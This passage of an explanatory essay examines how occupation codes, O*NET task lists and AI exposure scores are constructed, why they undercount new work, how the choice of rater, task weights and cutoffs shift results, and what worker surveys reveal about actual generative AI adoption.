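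Many annotators are also independent contractors. Employer surveys leave out the self-employed, so they are counted only in household surveys, which collect very brief job descriptions. The committee will list a mainly self-employed occupation only if it is recognizable from those descriptions. The SOC does not cover annotators in Kenya or the Philippines.

The choice of code matters for research on AI. Data Entry Keyers typically receive some of the highest exposure scores of any occupation. An annotator with that code looks like a clerk whom AI is about to replace, although she has her job because companies are building AI. (AI may well replace her later, but for different reasons than a clerk who types in invoices.)

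### Residual codes without scores

Workers in residual codes often have no exposure score, because raters need a task list to score an occupation and these codes often lack one. The people in a residual code may have no tasks in common, so a questionnaire about "the tasks of this occupation" would make little sense. O*NET collects no data for 93 of its titles, which are mostly residual codes and military occupations.

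O*NET can list new jobs between SOC revisions by dividing a residual code. O*NET (2024) describes adding new and emerging occupations from fast-growing sectors to its own list. Blockchain Engineers, for example, have their own O*NET code and tasks within Computer Occupations, All Other. Employment surveys use only the broader SOC code, so a researcher can score blockchain engineers' exposure to AI but can't find out from the surveys how many there are.

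International data have a similar but small gap. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines the International Labour Organization's exposure scores with employment data for 141 countries. The scores cover 427 of the 436 ISCO occupations. Of the nine without a score, three are armed-forces codes and six are residual codes, which cover leftover kinds of service managers, process control technicians, artistic and cultural workers, sales workers, handicraft workers and machine operators. ISCO's many other residual codes do have scores, including the two for software and database specialists, so a residual code can be scored when someone has collected tasks for it.

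Murugan and colleagues averaged the available scores within each of 40 broader groups, without filling in the missing ones, and multiplied the averages by employment. A sales worker in a leftover category with no score therefore receives the average score of the other sales occupations. Workers whose country reported no usable occupation group are left out of the calculation, which amounts to assuming their exposure equals the national average.

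Leaving out workers whose occupations have no score may have little effect on a national average. Suppose 5% of a country's workers are left out of the data, and their true exposure is 0.70 while everyone else's averages 0.30. The correct national figure is 0.32, so the omission lowers it by 0.02. The scores in the study run from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, so an error of that size would rarely change the overall results. The omission is a bigger problem for a study of job growth, because new work may be concentrated among those 5%. Some producers of scores, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimate the missing values from similar occupations, which keeps the workers in the data but assumes that their work resembles the work in those occupations.

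### Counting new job titles

Economists can find new work even when it has no occupation code of its own, because the Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 job titles. Clerks use the index to assign an occupation code to a written answer such as "wind turbine technician", and the Bureau adds titles as people report them. A title that was not in the previous edition is a sign of new work, once researchers have removed titles that only reword old ones.

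Lin (2011), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, compared successive official lists of occupations, including the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which O*NET replaced. New work was most common in cities that already had many college graduates and a wide variety of industries.

Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024), in *New Frontiers*, extended the comparison to every decade from 1940 to 2018. They estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. The index has no headcounts, so they inferred employment from the share of each occupation's titles that were new. The estimate could be too high or too low, because a new title may belong to a few specialists or to most of an occupation. Before 1980, new work appeared mainly in middle-paid production and clerical occupations. Since then it has appeared mainly in well-paid professional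 occupations and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" matches the text of patents to occupations. It separates inventions that resemble what workers do, which tend to automate their tasks, from inventions related to what workers produce, which tend to create new specialties. The two kinds often affect the same occupations, which is a reason not to read a high exposure score as a forecast of job losses. The occupations where AI takes over tasks may also be the ones where it creates new ones. But the job losses associated with automating inventions have grown since 1980, while the gains from the other kind have not.

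The index records new work late. The Bureau adds a title only after enough people do the job and describe it in similar words. Researchers then have to wait for a new edition and compare it with the old one. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in its 2000 edition, over forty years after the field got its name, and "sommelier" only in 2010. The series in *New Frontiers* ends in 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release.

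The long-run figure gives at least a rough idea of what to expect. If 60% of jobs came to have new titles over 78 years at a steady pace, about 1.2% of jobs moved to new titles each year. At that pace, four years after ChatGPT's release, between 4% and 5% of workers would hold a title that had appeared since then, for any reason. New work directly due to AI would be a fraction of that, unless AI is creating jobs much faster than earlier technologies did.

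### Why losses are easier to see than gains

When AI shrinks an old occupation, the loss appears under an established code with past data and an exposure score, but the jobs AI creates may be counted under any code. Exposure scores add to this imbalance because raters score a list of existing tasks, so new tasks that AI creates go unrated.

How much unlisted jobs bias an estimate depends on where coders put them. Suppose a researcher compares job growth in two occupations, one exposed to AI and one not, each with 1,000 workers. AI eliminates 100 jobs in the exposed occupation and creates 60 jobs of a new kind, and nothing else changes.

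| Where the 60 new jobs go | Exposed occupation | Unexposed occupation | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A residual code with no score, which the researcher drops | −10% | 0% | −10 points |
| The unexposed occupation | −10% | +6% | −16 points |
| The exposed occupation | −4% | 0% | −4 points |

The economy has lost 40 jobs on balance, or 2% of the total. The first row correctly counts the old jobs that disappeared but omits the new ones. In the second row, the loss looks larger because the new jobs raise the growth of the comparison group. The third row gives the right net change for an occupation that includes the new work, but a reader who took it as the number of jobs displaced would miss 60 of the 100 lost jobs. Estimates are therefore likely to overstate losses when new jobs go to residual or unexposed codes, but this bias disappears or reverses when they go to the occupations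 that AI affects most.

The strongest reason to think the bias is modest is that every title in the census index belongs to an existing code, so all the new work that Autor and colleagues counted was already inside an occupation that the statistics covered. Most prompt engineers who also write software are probably included in developer employment. Total employment is unaffected, since a job counts toward it whatever its code.

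On this evidence, missing codes probably distort headcounts less than descriptions of the work. Thousands of people with new duties can be counted under an existing code while its task list and exposure score stay the same. If others under that code lose their jobs, the gains and losses can cancel out in the headcount.

### Adding new tasks to old codes

O*NET can add new tasks without waiting for a SOC revision. Workers and occupational experts who fill in its questionnaires can write in tasks that the list lacks. Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System*, describe how analysts turn these suggestions into new task statements, with language-processing software now doing some of the review. O*NET publishes the new statements in its database as "emerging tasks", and workers rate them the next time it surveys the occupation.

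The process has two weaknesses for AI research. Emerging tasks have no ratings until the next survey, which may be years away, so a researcher who weights tasks by importance has to leave them out or guess their weights. And because suggestions come from people who fill in a questionnaire for an occupation, there are none from residual codes without a questionnaire, where new work is most likely to collect.

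O*NET has tried using ChatGPT to find tasks that involve drones, rather than waiting for workers to report them. A May 2025 report on its publication list covers this work, which O*NET presents as an initial step. A language model can search for new tasks in any occupation at any time, but someone still has to check that people do them. Researchers also found 79 tasks missing from O*NET by interviewing workers in six occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database*.

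The Labor Department is considering broader changes. In a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), it asked the public how to modernize O*NET, including how to make it more timely and detailed. Comments closed in August. The notice did not commit the department to any change.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has proposed a separate task list for AI research. Forecasters want to know how close AI is to automating this work because that could greatly speed up AI progress. The nearest O*NET occupation is Computer and Information Research Scientists, and the first of its 15 tasks is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that this could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does. A rater who must give one answer for the whole statement can't record that AI codes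 well but chooses experiments badly.

Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. For example, the category for running things covers watching training runs for problems, maintaining large computer clusters and keeping a deployed model available to users. The team split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks while a person directs it closely and puts the pieces together.

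Such a list could help companies describe what AI does in their own laboratories, and let surveys ask researchers how much AI speeds up their work on each task. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and that a list of what people do now may miss how AI systems would do research. For example, an AI system might not need to write a memo about its results.

The proposed headline measure, the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, changes whenever the team splits or merges tasks, a weakness it shares with simple exposure scores built on O*NET's tasks. Weighting the tasks by the hours researchers spend on them would fix this, but someone would first have to measure those hours.

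## Exposure scores computed from task lists

An occupation's exposure score is usually a weighted average of ratings of its O*NET tasks. The tasks and often the weights come from O*NET, and people or language models rate the tasks. Some studies have changed one of these inputs and kept the others fixed, which shows how much each contributes to the score.

### Rating tasks by time saved

Most later studies copy or respond to the method of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a team mostly from OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET and asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time each one takes. The quality had to stay the same, meaning that the person who receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task went into one of four classes:

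| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0 | No exposure: a language model cannot halve the time, or makes the result worse |
| E1 | Direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT is enough to halve the time |
| E2 | A chatbot is not enough, but extra software built on a language model could halve the time |
| E3 | Halving the time also requires the ability to handle images |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 in all their analyses, then scored the tasks in three ways. All three versions count an E1 task as 1 and an E0 task as 0, but they count an E2 task as 0, 0.5 or 1. Eloundou and colleagues used the 0.5 version as their main measure, and most later studies do the same. The half weight represents the extra investment that the software would need.

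The occupation's score is

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where each r is a task's rating and each w its weight. O*NET marks tasks as core or supplemental, and core tasks get twice the weight.

An invented occupation has six core tasks, each with a weight of 2, and three supplemental tasks, each with a weight of 1, for a total of 15. Two core tasks and one supplemental task are E1, three core tasks are E2, and the rest are E0. The E1 tasks contribute 5 and the E2 tasks up to 6. The score is 5/15, or 0.33, if only direct exposure counts, 0.53 if E2 tasks get half weight, and 0.73 if they get full weight. An analyst who calls an occupation "highly exposed" above 0.5 would include this one with the half or full weight, but not if only direct exposure counts.

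With the half weight, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. By their human raters' judgments, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49% did with extra software. These figures describe AI in early 2023, when the raters had the models behind the first ChatGPT in mind.

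### Rating abilities instead of tasks

Felten, Raj and Seamans built their 2021 index from O*NET's ratings of how much each occupation relies on 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity, rather than from task statements. They asked online survey workers whether each of ten AI applications, including image recognition and translation, was related to each ability. They then added up the answers to get an exposure value for each ability. An occupation's score is the average of these values, with more weight on the abilities that matter more in that occupation.

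The index doesn't use task statements, so it doesn't matter whether O*NET lists "supervise programmers" once or twice. But it measures something vaguer. Speech recognition is related to oral comprehension whether or not it saves a nurse time, and the raters never considered nurses.

Researchers often treat the two kinds of score as measures of the same thing. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, expresses the Felten and Eloundou scores in standard deviations. It warns that this makes the results easier to compare but does not make the two scores cover the same technology. An office clerk may be one standard deviation above average on both, on the Felten score because ten AI applications relate to her abilities and on the Eloundou score because a chatbot could draft her letters.

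### What the task list contributes

Each task statement gets a single exposure label, which is a problem when the statement combines different kinds of work. For example, one task for chemistry professors is preparing and delivering lectures, and its label depends on whether the rater thinks about the preparation or the delivery.

Broader descriptions make exposure labels less consistent. The human raters in the 2023 study mostly judged detailed work activities, usually without knowing the occupation. One activity, executing sales or other financial transactions, covered both casino cashiers who cash checks at a window and online merchants who send e-mail confirmations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this led to evident discrepancies in the labels.

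The average also treats tasks as independent. If AI lets a paralegal draft twice as many contracts, the lawyer who checks them may become the bottleneck, and the firm may finish hardly any more contracts. Neither person's score would reflect this. Eloundou and colleagues note that some tasks have to wait for others, and that their analysis would be largely invalid if task lists described people's work poorly.

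Exposure scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. Doubling the weight of core tasks is a rough rule, because a task that fills half the week still gets the same weight as a ten-minute task in the same group. The 2023 team also tried O*NET's importance ratings and found no significant change in their overall results, but they conceded that ignoring importance produced some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

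### Weighting tasks by how often workers do them

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, replace such rules with estimates of the task share, using O*NET's seven-step scale of how often workers do each task. They turn the steps into yearly counts: 1, 4, 24 and 104 for the four lowest steps, 260 for "daily", 780 for "several times a day" and 2,080 for "hourly or more". For each task, they average the counts over all workers in the occupation, using zero for those who never do it. A task's share is its average count divided by the sum of the average counts for all the occupation's tasks.

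O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so the method treats each performance of any task as taking the same amount of time. A hypothetical bookkeeping job shows how this can affect an exposure score. Half of the bookkeepers answer e-mails hourly and the others never do, for an average of 1,040 times a year. All of them process invoices daily and close the accounts four times a year. An e-mail takes three minutes, a day's invoices take two hours, and closing the accounts takes 40 hours.

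| Task | Rating | Equal weight | Task share from counts | Share of actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer e-mails | 1 | 33% | 80% | 7% |
| Process invoices | 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 71% |
| Close the accounts | 0 | 33% | 0.3% | 22% |
| **Exposure score** | | **0.50** | **0.90** | **0.43** |

Here the estimated task shares do worse than equal weights. I deliberately chose very different durations, and real occupations have more tasks over which such differences can average out. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare, long tasks. To test this, they assumed that non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, and the original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they assumed five times as long, the figure fell to 56%. They think durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, but that limit seems too low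 for anyone who both answers e-mails and writes an annual budget.

Their results still give good reason to doubt equal weights. A typical occupation has 19 tasks, so any three would get 16% of the weight if all counted equally. By the estimated shares, the top three tasks account for about 31% of the work on average. The researchers also compared their shares with pay. Each standard deviation increase in how concentrated an occupation is on a few tasks is associated with about 6% higher pay when concentration is measured with the estimated shares, but about 4% lower pay when it is measured with O*NET's importance ratings. They consider the first result more plausible, since specialists tend to be paid for expertise. This evidence is indirect, and time diaries would be a much better check.

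Measured exposure also depends on whether tasks are weighted by working time or by pay. Using the 2023 ratings, Bouquet and Sheffi find that tasks exposed only with extra software make up 42% of working time but 51% of the total wage bill, because better-paid people do more of them.

### How much should unbuilt software count?

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) measured how much exposure scores depend on the half weight for software. They built a new index and compared it with their benchmark, the 2023 GPT-4 ratings.

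For the new index, seven openly available language models rated every task in version 30.2 of O*NET. The classes stayed the same, but the ratings assumed a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. In one run, the models received little more than the occupation and the task. In another, they also received up to five passages from news articles and research, and six facts about working conditions, such as how often people in the occupation talk face to face. This run also required them to split each task into parts and label the whole task by the part that takes the most time.

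The team then combined the seven ratings into a plain average and a calibrated index, which weights the seven models to bring the result closer to observed exposure, a measure based on logs of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. For both, they averaged the task scores using Bouquet and Sheffi's task shares and counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, using May 2021 employment data. The table gives the counts in millions, with the extra information included in both versions of the new index.

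| Weight on tasks that need extra software | 2023 benchmark | New index, plain average | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the benchmark, the number of highly exposed workers goes from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, or from about 4% to 57% of the workers covered, even though no ratings change. Average exposure changes much less, from 0.15 to 0.56. The count changes so much because many occupations are near the cutoff of 0.5, and all the workers in an occupation cross it together.

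The new index changes less with the weight given to the software class because its models put 12% to 24% of tasks in that class, compared with 41% in the benchmark. The calibrated index therefore counts fewer exposed workers than the benchmark at weights of 0.5 or more. At weights of 0.25 or less, it counts more because it measures more direct exposure.

Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much credit to give unbuilt software. This is true of software that is still unbuilt, but the 2023 labels were partly a forecast, and three years later researchers can check which tools exist. The new ratings are a rough attempt to do so. Of the tasks that the benchmark put in the software class, the calibrated index moves 18% up to direct exposure, including lawyers' preparation of legal briefs, and 41% down to no exposure, including architects' visits to building sites. The ratings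 are rough because small models made them, so they may understate what the best systems can do, and because no outside experts have checked them.

Without the extra information given to the models, the calibrated index would put 49.9 million workers above 0.5 instead of 30.1 million. The information mainly lowered the scores and did not make the models better at identifying the tasks for which people use Claude.

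The order of occupations is much more stable. At the half weight, the benchmark and the calibrated index have a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean an identical order), even though the raters, the rubric and the task weights all changed. This is reassuring for a study that only compares the most exposed occupations with the least exposed. But the correlation falls to 0.54 when only direct exposure counts.

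Even at 0.91, where the two lists look alike overall, scores for single occupations can differ widely. Court reporters score 0.96 under the benchmark but only 0.21 under the calibrated index. General pediatricians drop from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. A retraining program that relied on one occupation's score could make a serious mistake.

### Changing only the rater

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) kept the tasks and the 2023 rubric but replaced GPT-4 with the newer models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the task labels.

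As with the software weight, a cutoff makes the disagreement look larger. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the study, reports that one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51% there. (In an opinion piece, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes 14% and 51% as shares of occupations with high exposure, which is a different quantity from average exposure.)

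Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate AI's effect on employment. The estimates for individual workers differed in size by a factor of 2.4. Across counties, employment fell as exposure increased under one set of scores, and the fall was statistically significant. Under another set, employment rose with exposure, but the rise was not statistically significant.

The estimated effect changed sign between models, so the models must have ranked occupations differently. If their scores had differed only in level or spread, the effect could have changed in size but not in sign. Yin confirms that the rankings differ in the Northwestern University article, saying that they "barely correlate". For example, accountants rank much higher under Claude 4.5 than under Gemini 2.5. But the estimated rise in employment could be due to chance, which makes it weak evidence, so Yin goes too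 far in the opinion piece when she writes that one model's scores predicted employment gains.

These rankings are hard to reconcile with the 0.91 that Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi found. One likely reason for the difference is that they averaged seven models, which cancels some of each model's quirks. Another may be the weight given to exposure through software. Yin's opinion piece refers to "high direct exposure", and raters seem to agree least about direct exposure. In the 2023 study, human and GPT-4 ratings of tasks had a correlation of only 0.22 when direct exposure alone counted, against 0.59 when exposure through software also counted at half weight.

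That correlation of 0.22 is easy to overlook because Eloundou and colleagues also report that the two raters agreed on 81% of tasks. This is only a little better than chance. Each rater marked about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree on about 75% of all tasks, mostly by both answering "not exposed".

A single model's labels can also change with its settings. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports a test that changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels. When the models also received passages about current AI and facts about the occupation, fewer than 1.6% changed, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

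Tomei and Klein Teeselink show that models do not have to disagree this much. They had three models from 2026 score how easily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. The models gave zero to any task they judged to need a body and rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight questions, such as whether someone can check the result and whether software can simulate the setting. The main model's occupation scores had correlations of 0.97 with those from the other two.

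Averaging eight answers on a ten-point scale probably makes scores more stable, since one odd answer moves the average only slightly but can move a task from 0 to 1 under the 2023 rubric. Part of the high correlation between models comes from physical tasks such as dishwashing, because about 44% of tasks scored zero and the models rarely disagreed about which ones. A finer rubric may therefore fix much of the instability, but agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

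Yin and colleagues regard the approach as circular because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring. Human raters are not an easy alternative. Those in the 2023 study knew language models well but came from few occupations, and they judged work that most of them had never done.

### Task lists from other countries

Analysts outside the United States often reuse the 2023 scores. Cohere (2026) traced their spread into policy analysis and found that their limits in time, place and occupational detail compound as analysts apply the scores elsewhere. A bookkeeper in Warsaw may do different tasks from one in Ohio, even when their occupation codes are matched.

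The International Labour Organization (ILO) built an index that does not depend on US tasks. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, started from the 29,753 task descriptions in Poland's national classification, which follows ISCO but is more detailed. They sampled 2,861 of these and collected 52,558 judgments from 1,640 workers in Poland about how far AI could automate them. A smaller group of international experts also gave their views. The team then used the workers' judgments and the experts' views to build an AI system that predicted scores for the remaining Polish tasks and for the tasks in ISCO's own documentation.

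Clerical occupations were the most exposed, as they are in many studies that use O*NET, the US task list. Finding the same broad pattern with a different list suggests that the US list does not cause it. About one worker in four worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3% were in the most exposed group.

Comparing the ILO index with American ones is a weak test of whether US task lists work abroad. The ILO team changed the raters and the question along with the list, so any of the three could explain the differences. A better test would have the same raters judge the Polish and US tasks for the same occupations. The index also gives each occupation one score for the whole world, so a clerk in Burundi who keeps her records on paper gets the same score as one in Warsaw with a modern accounting system.

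National lists, like O*NET, miss differences between workers in the same occupation. An ILO brief, *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), reports substantial variation within occupational groups and that the choice of method greatly changes which jobs look exposed. Older measures of automation pointed to low-paid routine work, while recent ones point to analytical and managerial jobs. To capture differences between workers, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) has language models rate the tasks in a British survey of workers, then scores each job from the tasks the worker reports, so two people with the same occupation code can get different scores.

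### The official US exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS combined five existing measures rather than rating tasks itself.

Three of the five exposure scores measure what AI could do in theory: the Felten index, the Eloundou scores, and an index by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the Eloundou rubric. The other two use logs of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

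BLS first replaced every score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score on the same measure. An occupation that scores higher than 600 of the 831 gets a rank of 0.72. Eloundou and colleagues had published six versions of their scores by applying three software weights to both human and GPT-4 ratings, and BLS used the median of each occupation's six ranks.

Some measures don't score every occupation, so 211 of the 4,155 possible ranks were missing. The Bureau estimated these from the other measures and from the occupation's major group in the SOC. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the occupations into four groups by these two medians. Only 5% of the ranks were missing, but they all fall in 75 occupations, which lack almost three of their five ranks on average,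 so the groups assigned to these occupations are largely guesses.

Percentile ranks are a sensible response to the disagreements over levels, because they stay the same if one model rates everything higher than another. But the categories can't show whether exposure is high or low in absolute terms, or whether it is rising. If AI improved equally at every occupation's tasks, no occupation would change category.

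The five measures also overlap. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the Eloundou rubric, and Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that AI could speed up according to the Eloundou ratings. A mistake in those 2023 ratings can therefore affect the categories through more than one measure, and taking the median does not remove it.

BLS says its categories do not forecast employment, wages or adoption, or separate tasks that AI takes over from tasks it helps people with. An occupation in the low category is not necessarily safe. The three theoretical measures are based on AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, and the usage data may overrepresent early adopters. All five measures treat an occupation's tasks, abilities or activities as independent of each other.

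The Bureau also warns that the categories depend on the list of occupations. Suppose 415 of the 831 occupations score below court clerks on some measure, which gives court clerks a rank of 0.50. If the 2028 SOC split 30 of those 415 occupations in two, and each half kept the original score, 445 of 861 would score below court clerks. The clerks' rank would rise to 0.52, although neither AI nor the work of court clerks had changed.

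## What workers report about their own tasks

Surveys that ask workers what they do can show how much tasks differ among people with the same occupation code, which exposure scores can't. Economists ran such surveys before generative AI existed, and used data from one to sharply lower a famous estimate of how many jobs computers could take over.

### Why 47% became 9%

Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, surveyed about 2,500 American workers, asking, for instance, how often they solved problems that took at least half an hour and how much of the day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. The answers varied substantially among people in the same occupation. Those who reported more analytical work than others in their occupation tended to earn more, a pattern that careless answers would not have produced.

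In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne assessed whole occupations instead. Together with machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether computers could do each one. They trained a model on these judgments, using O*NET's ratings of skills that were hard for computers, such as persuasion and finger dexterity, and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of US workers were in occupations with more than a 70% risk of automation.

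Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, calculated a separate automation risk for each worker. They used an OECD survey that asks adults how often they do things like giving presentations or advising others at work. They gave each American in the survey the Frey and Osborne risk for their occupation, then estimated how this risk varied with the tasks people reported and recalculated each person's risk from their own tasks. Only 9% of US workers had a recalculated risk above 70%.

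Bookkeeping clerks show how the two estimates can differ so much. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98% risk of automation, but only 24% of the clerks in the OECD survey did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. Such contact lowered a job's estimated risk in the model.

Most of the drop from 47% to 9% comes from measuring risk by worker instead of by occupation. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), the same three economists assigned each worker the risk of their occupation and got 38%. Using each worker's own tasks lowered this to 9%. The difference between 47% and 38% probably comes from the different data and coarser occupation codes.

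Frey and Osborne replied that the worker-level model also used characteristics such as sex and education, although whether a computer can do a job doesn't depend on who holds it. A more basic problem is that this kind of calculation pulls everyone's estimated risk toward the middle, even when the occupation's estimate is right for everyone in it.

Suppose half of all workers are in an occupation with a risk of 0.9 and half in one with a risk of 0.1, and these risks are exactly right. In a survey, 30% of the first group and 70% of the second say they often deal with customers. The model assigns each worker the average risk of everyone who gave the same answer, which is 0.34 for those who said yes and 0.66 for those who said no. The share of workers above 0.7 falls from 50% to zero, although no job is harder to automate than its original score implied.

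Later estimates from the same OECD survey vary widely. The consulting firm PwC put the share of US jobs at high risk of automation at 38% in 2017, while Nedelkoska and Quintini, in a 2018 OECD paper, put the average for 32 countries at 14%. Worker-level data leave little doubt that people with the same occupation code do different tasks, but the number of jobs counted as high-risk depends heavily on the statistical model.

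### How to ask 14,000 workers about their tasks

The best current evidence on AI comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from almost 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Unlike logs of AI conversations, the survey covers people who don't use AI, and it starts by asking respondents for their occupation.

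Respondents type in their occupation and see matching titles from a list of more than 40,000. About 40% pick one of these. The others choose among the five SOC occupations that an automatic coder ranks as most likely, given their job title and industry. About 4% of workers answer "none of the above", and Bick and colleagues drop them from the sample. This group may well include many of the people whose jobs are too new for the SOC.

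In the survey by Bick and colleagues, workers pick their own occupation codes, whereas in the Current Population Survey coders assign them. Workers know their jobs better than coders do but know the SOC much less well, so it isn't obvious which method leads to fewer mistakes. Bick and colleagues report no error rate. Before weighting, the shares of workers in 22 broad occupation groups have a correlation of 0.85 with those in the Current Population Survey, but this check misses errors that cancel out across workers.

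Each respondent then sees the ten detailed work activities that O*NET rates as most important for her occupation and ticks the ones she performs. If she uses generative AI for her job, she also ticks the activities she regularly uses it for. The adoption rate of an activity is the number of people who use AI for it divided by the number who perform it.

Bick and colleagues chose work activities because O*NET's task statements are long and technical. For example, one statement describes measuring the spacing of copy and illustrations on a page with a printer's ruler, and the matching activity is proofreading documents to ensure accuracy. Respondents can understand the activity quickly, but a chatbot is much better at proofreading than at measuring spacing with a ruler.

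The survey recruits from a commercial online panel, whose members may be more comfortable with new software than other people. The team weights the answers to match the Current Population Survey on age, education, employment and other characteristics, and its figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that sampled home addresses at random. The online survey probably misses some AI use, because people may not think of automatic writing suggestions as generative AI.

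### People with the same code do different things

On average, workers ticked 4.7 of the ten activities that were supposed to be the most important parts of their jobs, and more than half ticked four or fewer. Haste may explain some of the gap. About 15% ticked exactly one activity while only 11% ticked two, which suggests that some people ticked the first one that fit and moved on. But unless haste explains most of the gap, the typical worker does less than half of what an exposure score assumes.

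In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the paper by Bick and colleagues. They calculated adoption rates for occupations and activities with at least 20 respondents. The table weights occupations by the number of workers in them and activities by the number of respondents who perform them.

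| Share of workers who use AI | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 19% | 57% |
| 20% to 50% | 41% | 40% |
| 50% to 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Above 70% | 16% | 0% |

About four in five occupations have adoption above 20%, but only one in six is above 70%. Rates range from 5% for animal caretakers and 8% for receptionists to 81% for computer programmers and 87% for computer and information research scientists.

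The highest figure for any single activity is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. An occupation can still reach 80% because its members use AI for different parts of the job. One security analyst might use it to write reports but not to analyze data, while another does the reverse.

Partial adoption shrinks the differences economists find between occupations. Suppose AI raises the output of everyone who uses it by 10%, and occupations don't otherwise differ. About 79% of software developers use AI, against 10% of licensed practical nurses, so a comparison of the two would show an output gap of about 7 percentage points. Two occupations with adoption rates of 50% and 30% would differ by only 2 points. A researcher who knows the adoption rates can recover the 10% by dividing the output gap by the difference in adoption rates, but exposure scores alone don't allow this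 correction.

### How well occupations and scores predict AI use

Workers' occupations explain a little under 18% of the variation in whether they use AI. Because the outcome is yes or no, this share can be low even when AI use differs widely between occupations. It would also be about 18% in an economy with two equally large occupations, one where 24% of workers use AI and one where 66% do. The occupation code is therefore quite informative about groups but a poor guide to any one person.

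Exposure scores predict use by individual workers less than half as well as the occupation itself, at 8% to 9%. They do much better when the question is which occupations use AI most:

| Exposure score | Variation in adoption across occupations that it explains |
|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues (2021), based on abilities | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, full weight for extra software | 50% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, half weight | 40% |
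| Webb (2020), based on the text of patents | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, chatbot only | 5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018), machine learning | 0.6% |

(Bick and colleagues give the range as 5% to 53%, which leaves out the last row of their own results.)

These results bear on the dispute over how much exposure scores should count software that did not exist in 2023. Scores that count it fully are best at ranking occupations by AI use in 2025 and 2026, scores that give it half weight do less well, and scores that ignore it are nearly useless for this. Full weight may still give the wrong level of exposure, because a score can rank occupations well and be too high for all of them.

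The Felten index does slightly better than any of the task-based scores, although it uses no task statements and predates ChatGPT. If the goal is only to rank occupations, the detail in O*NET's task lists seems to add little.

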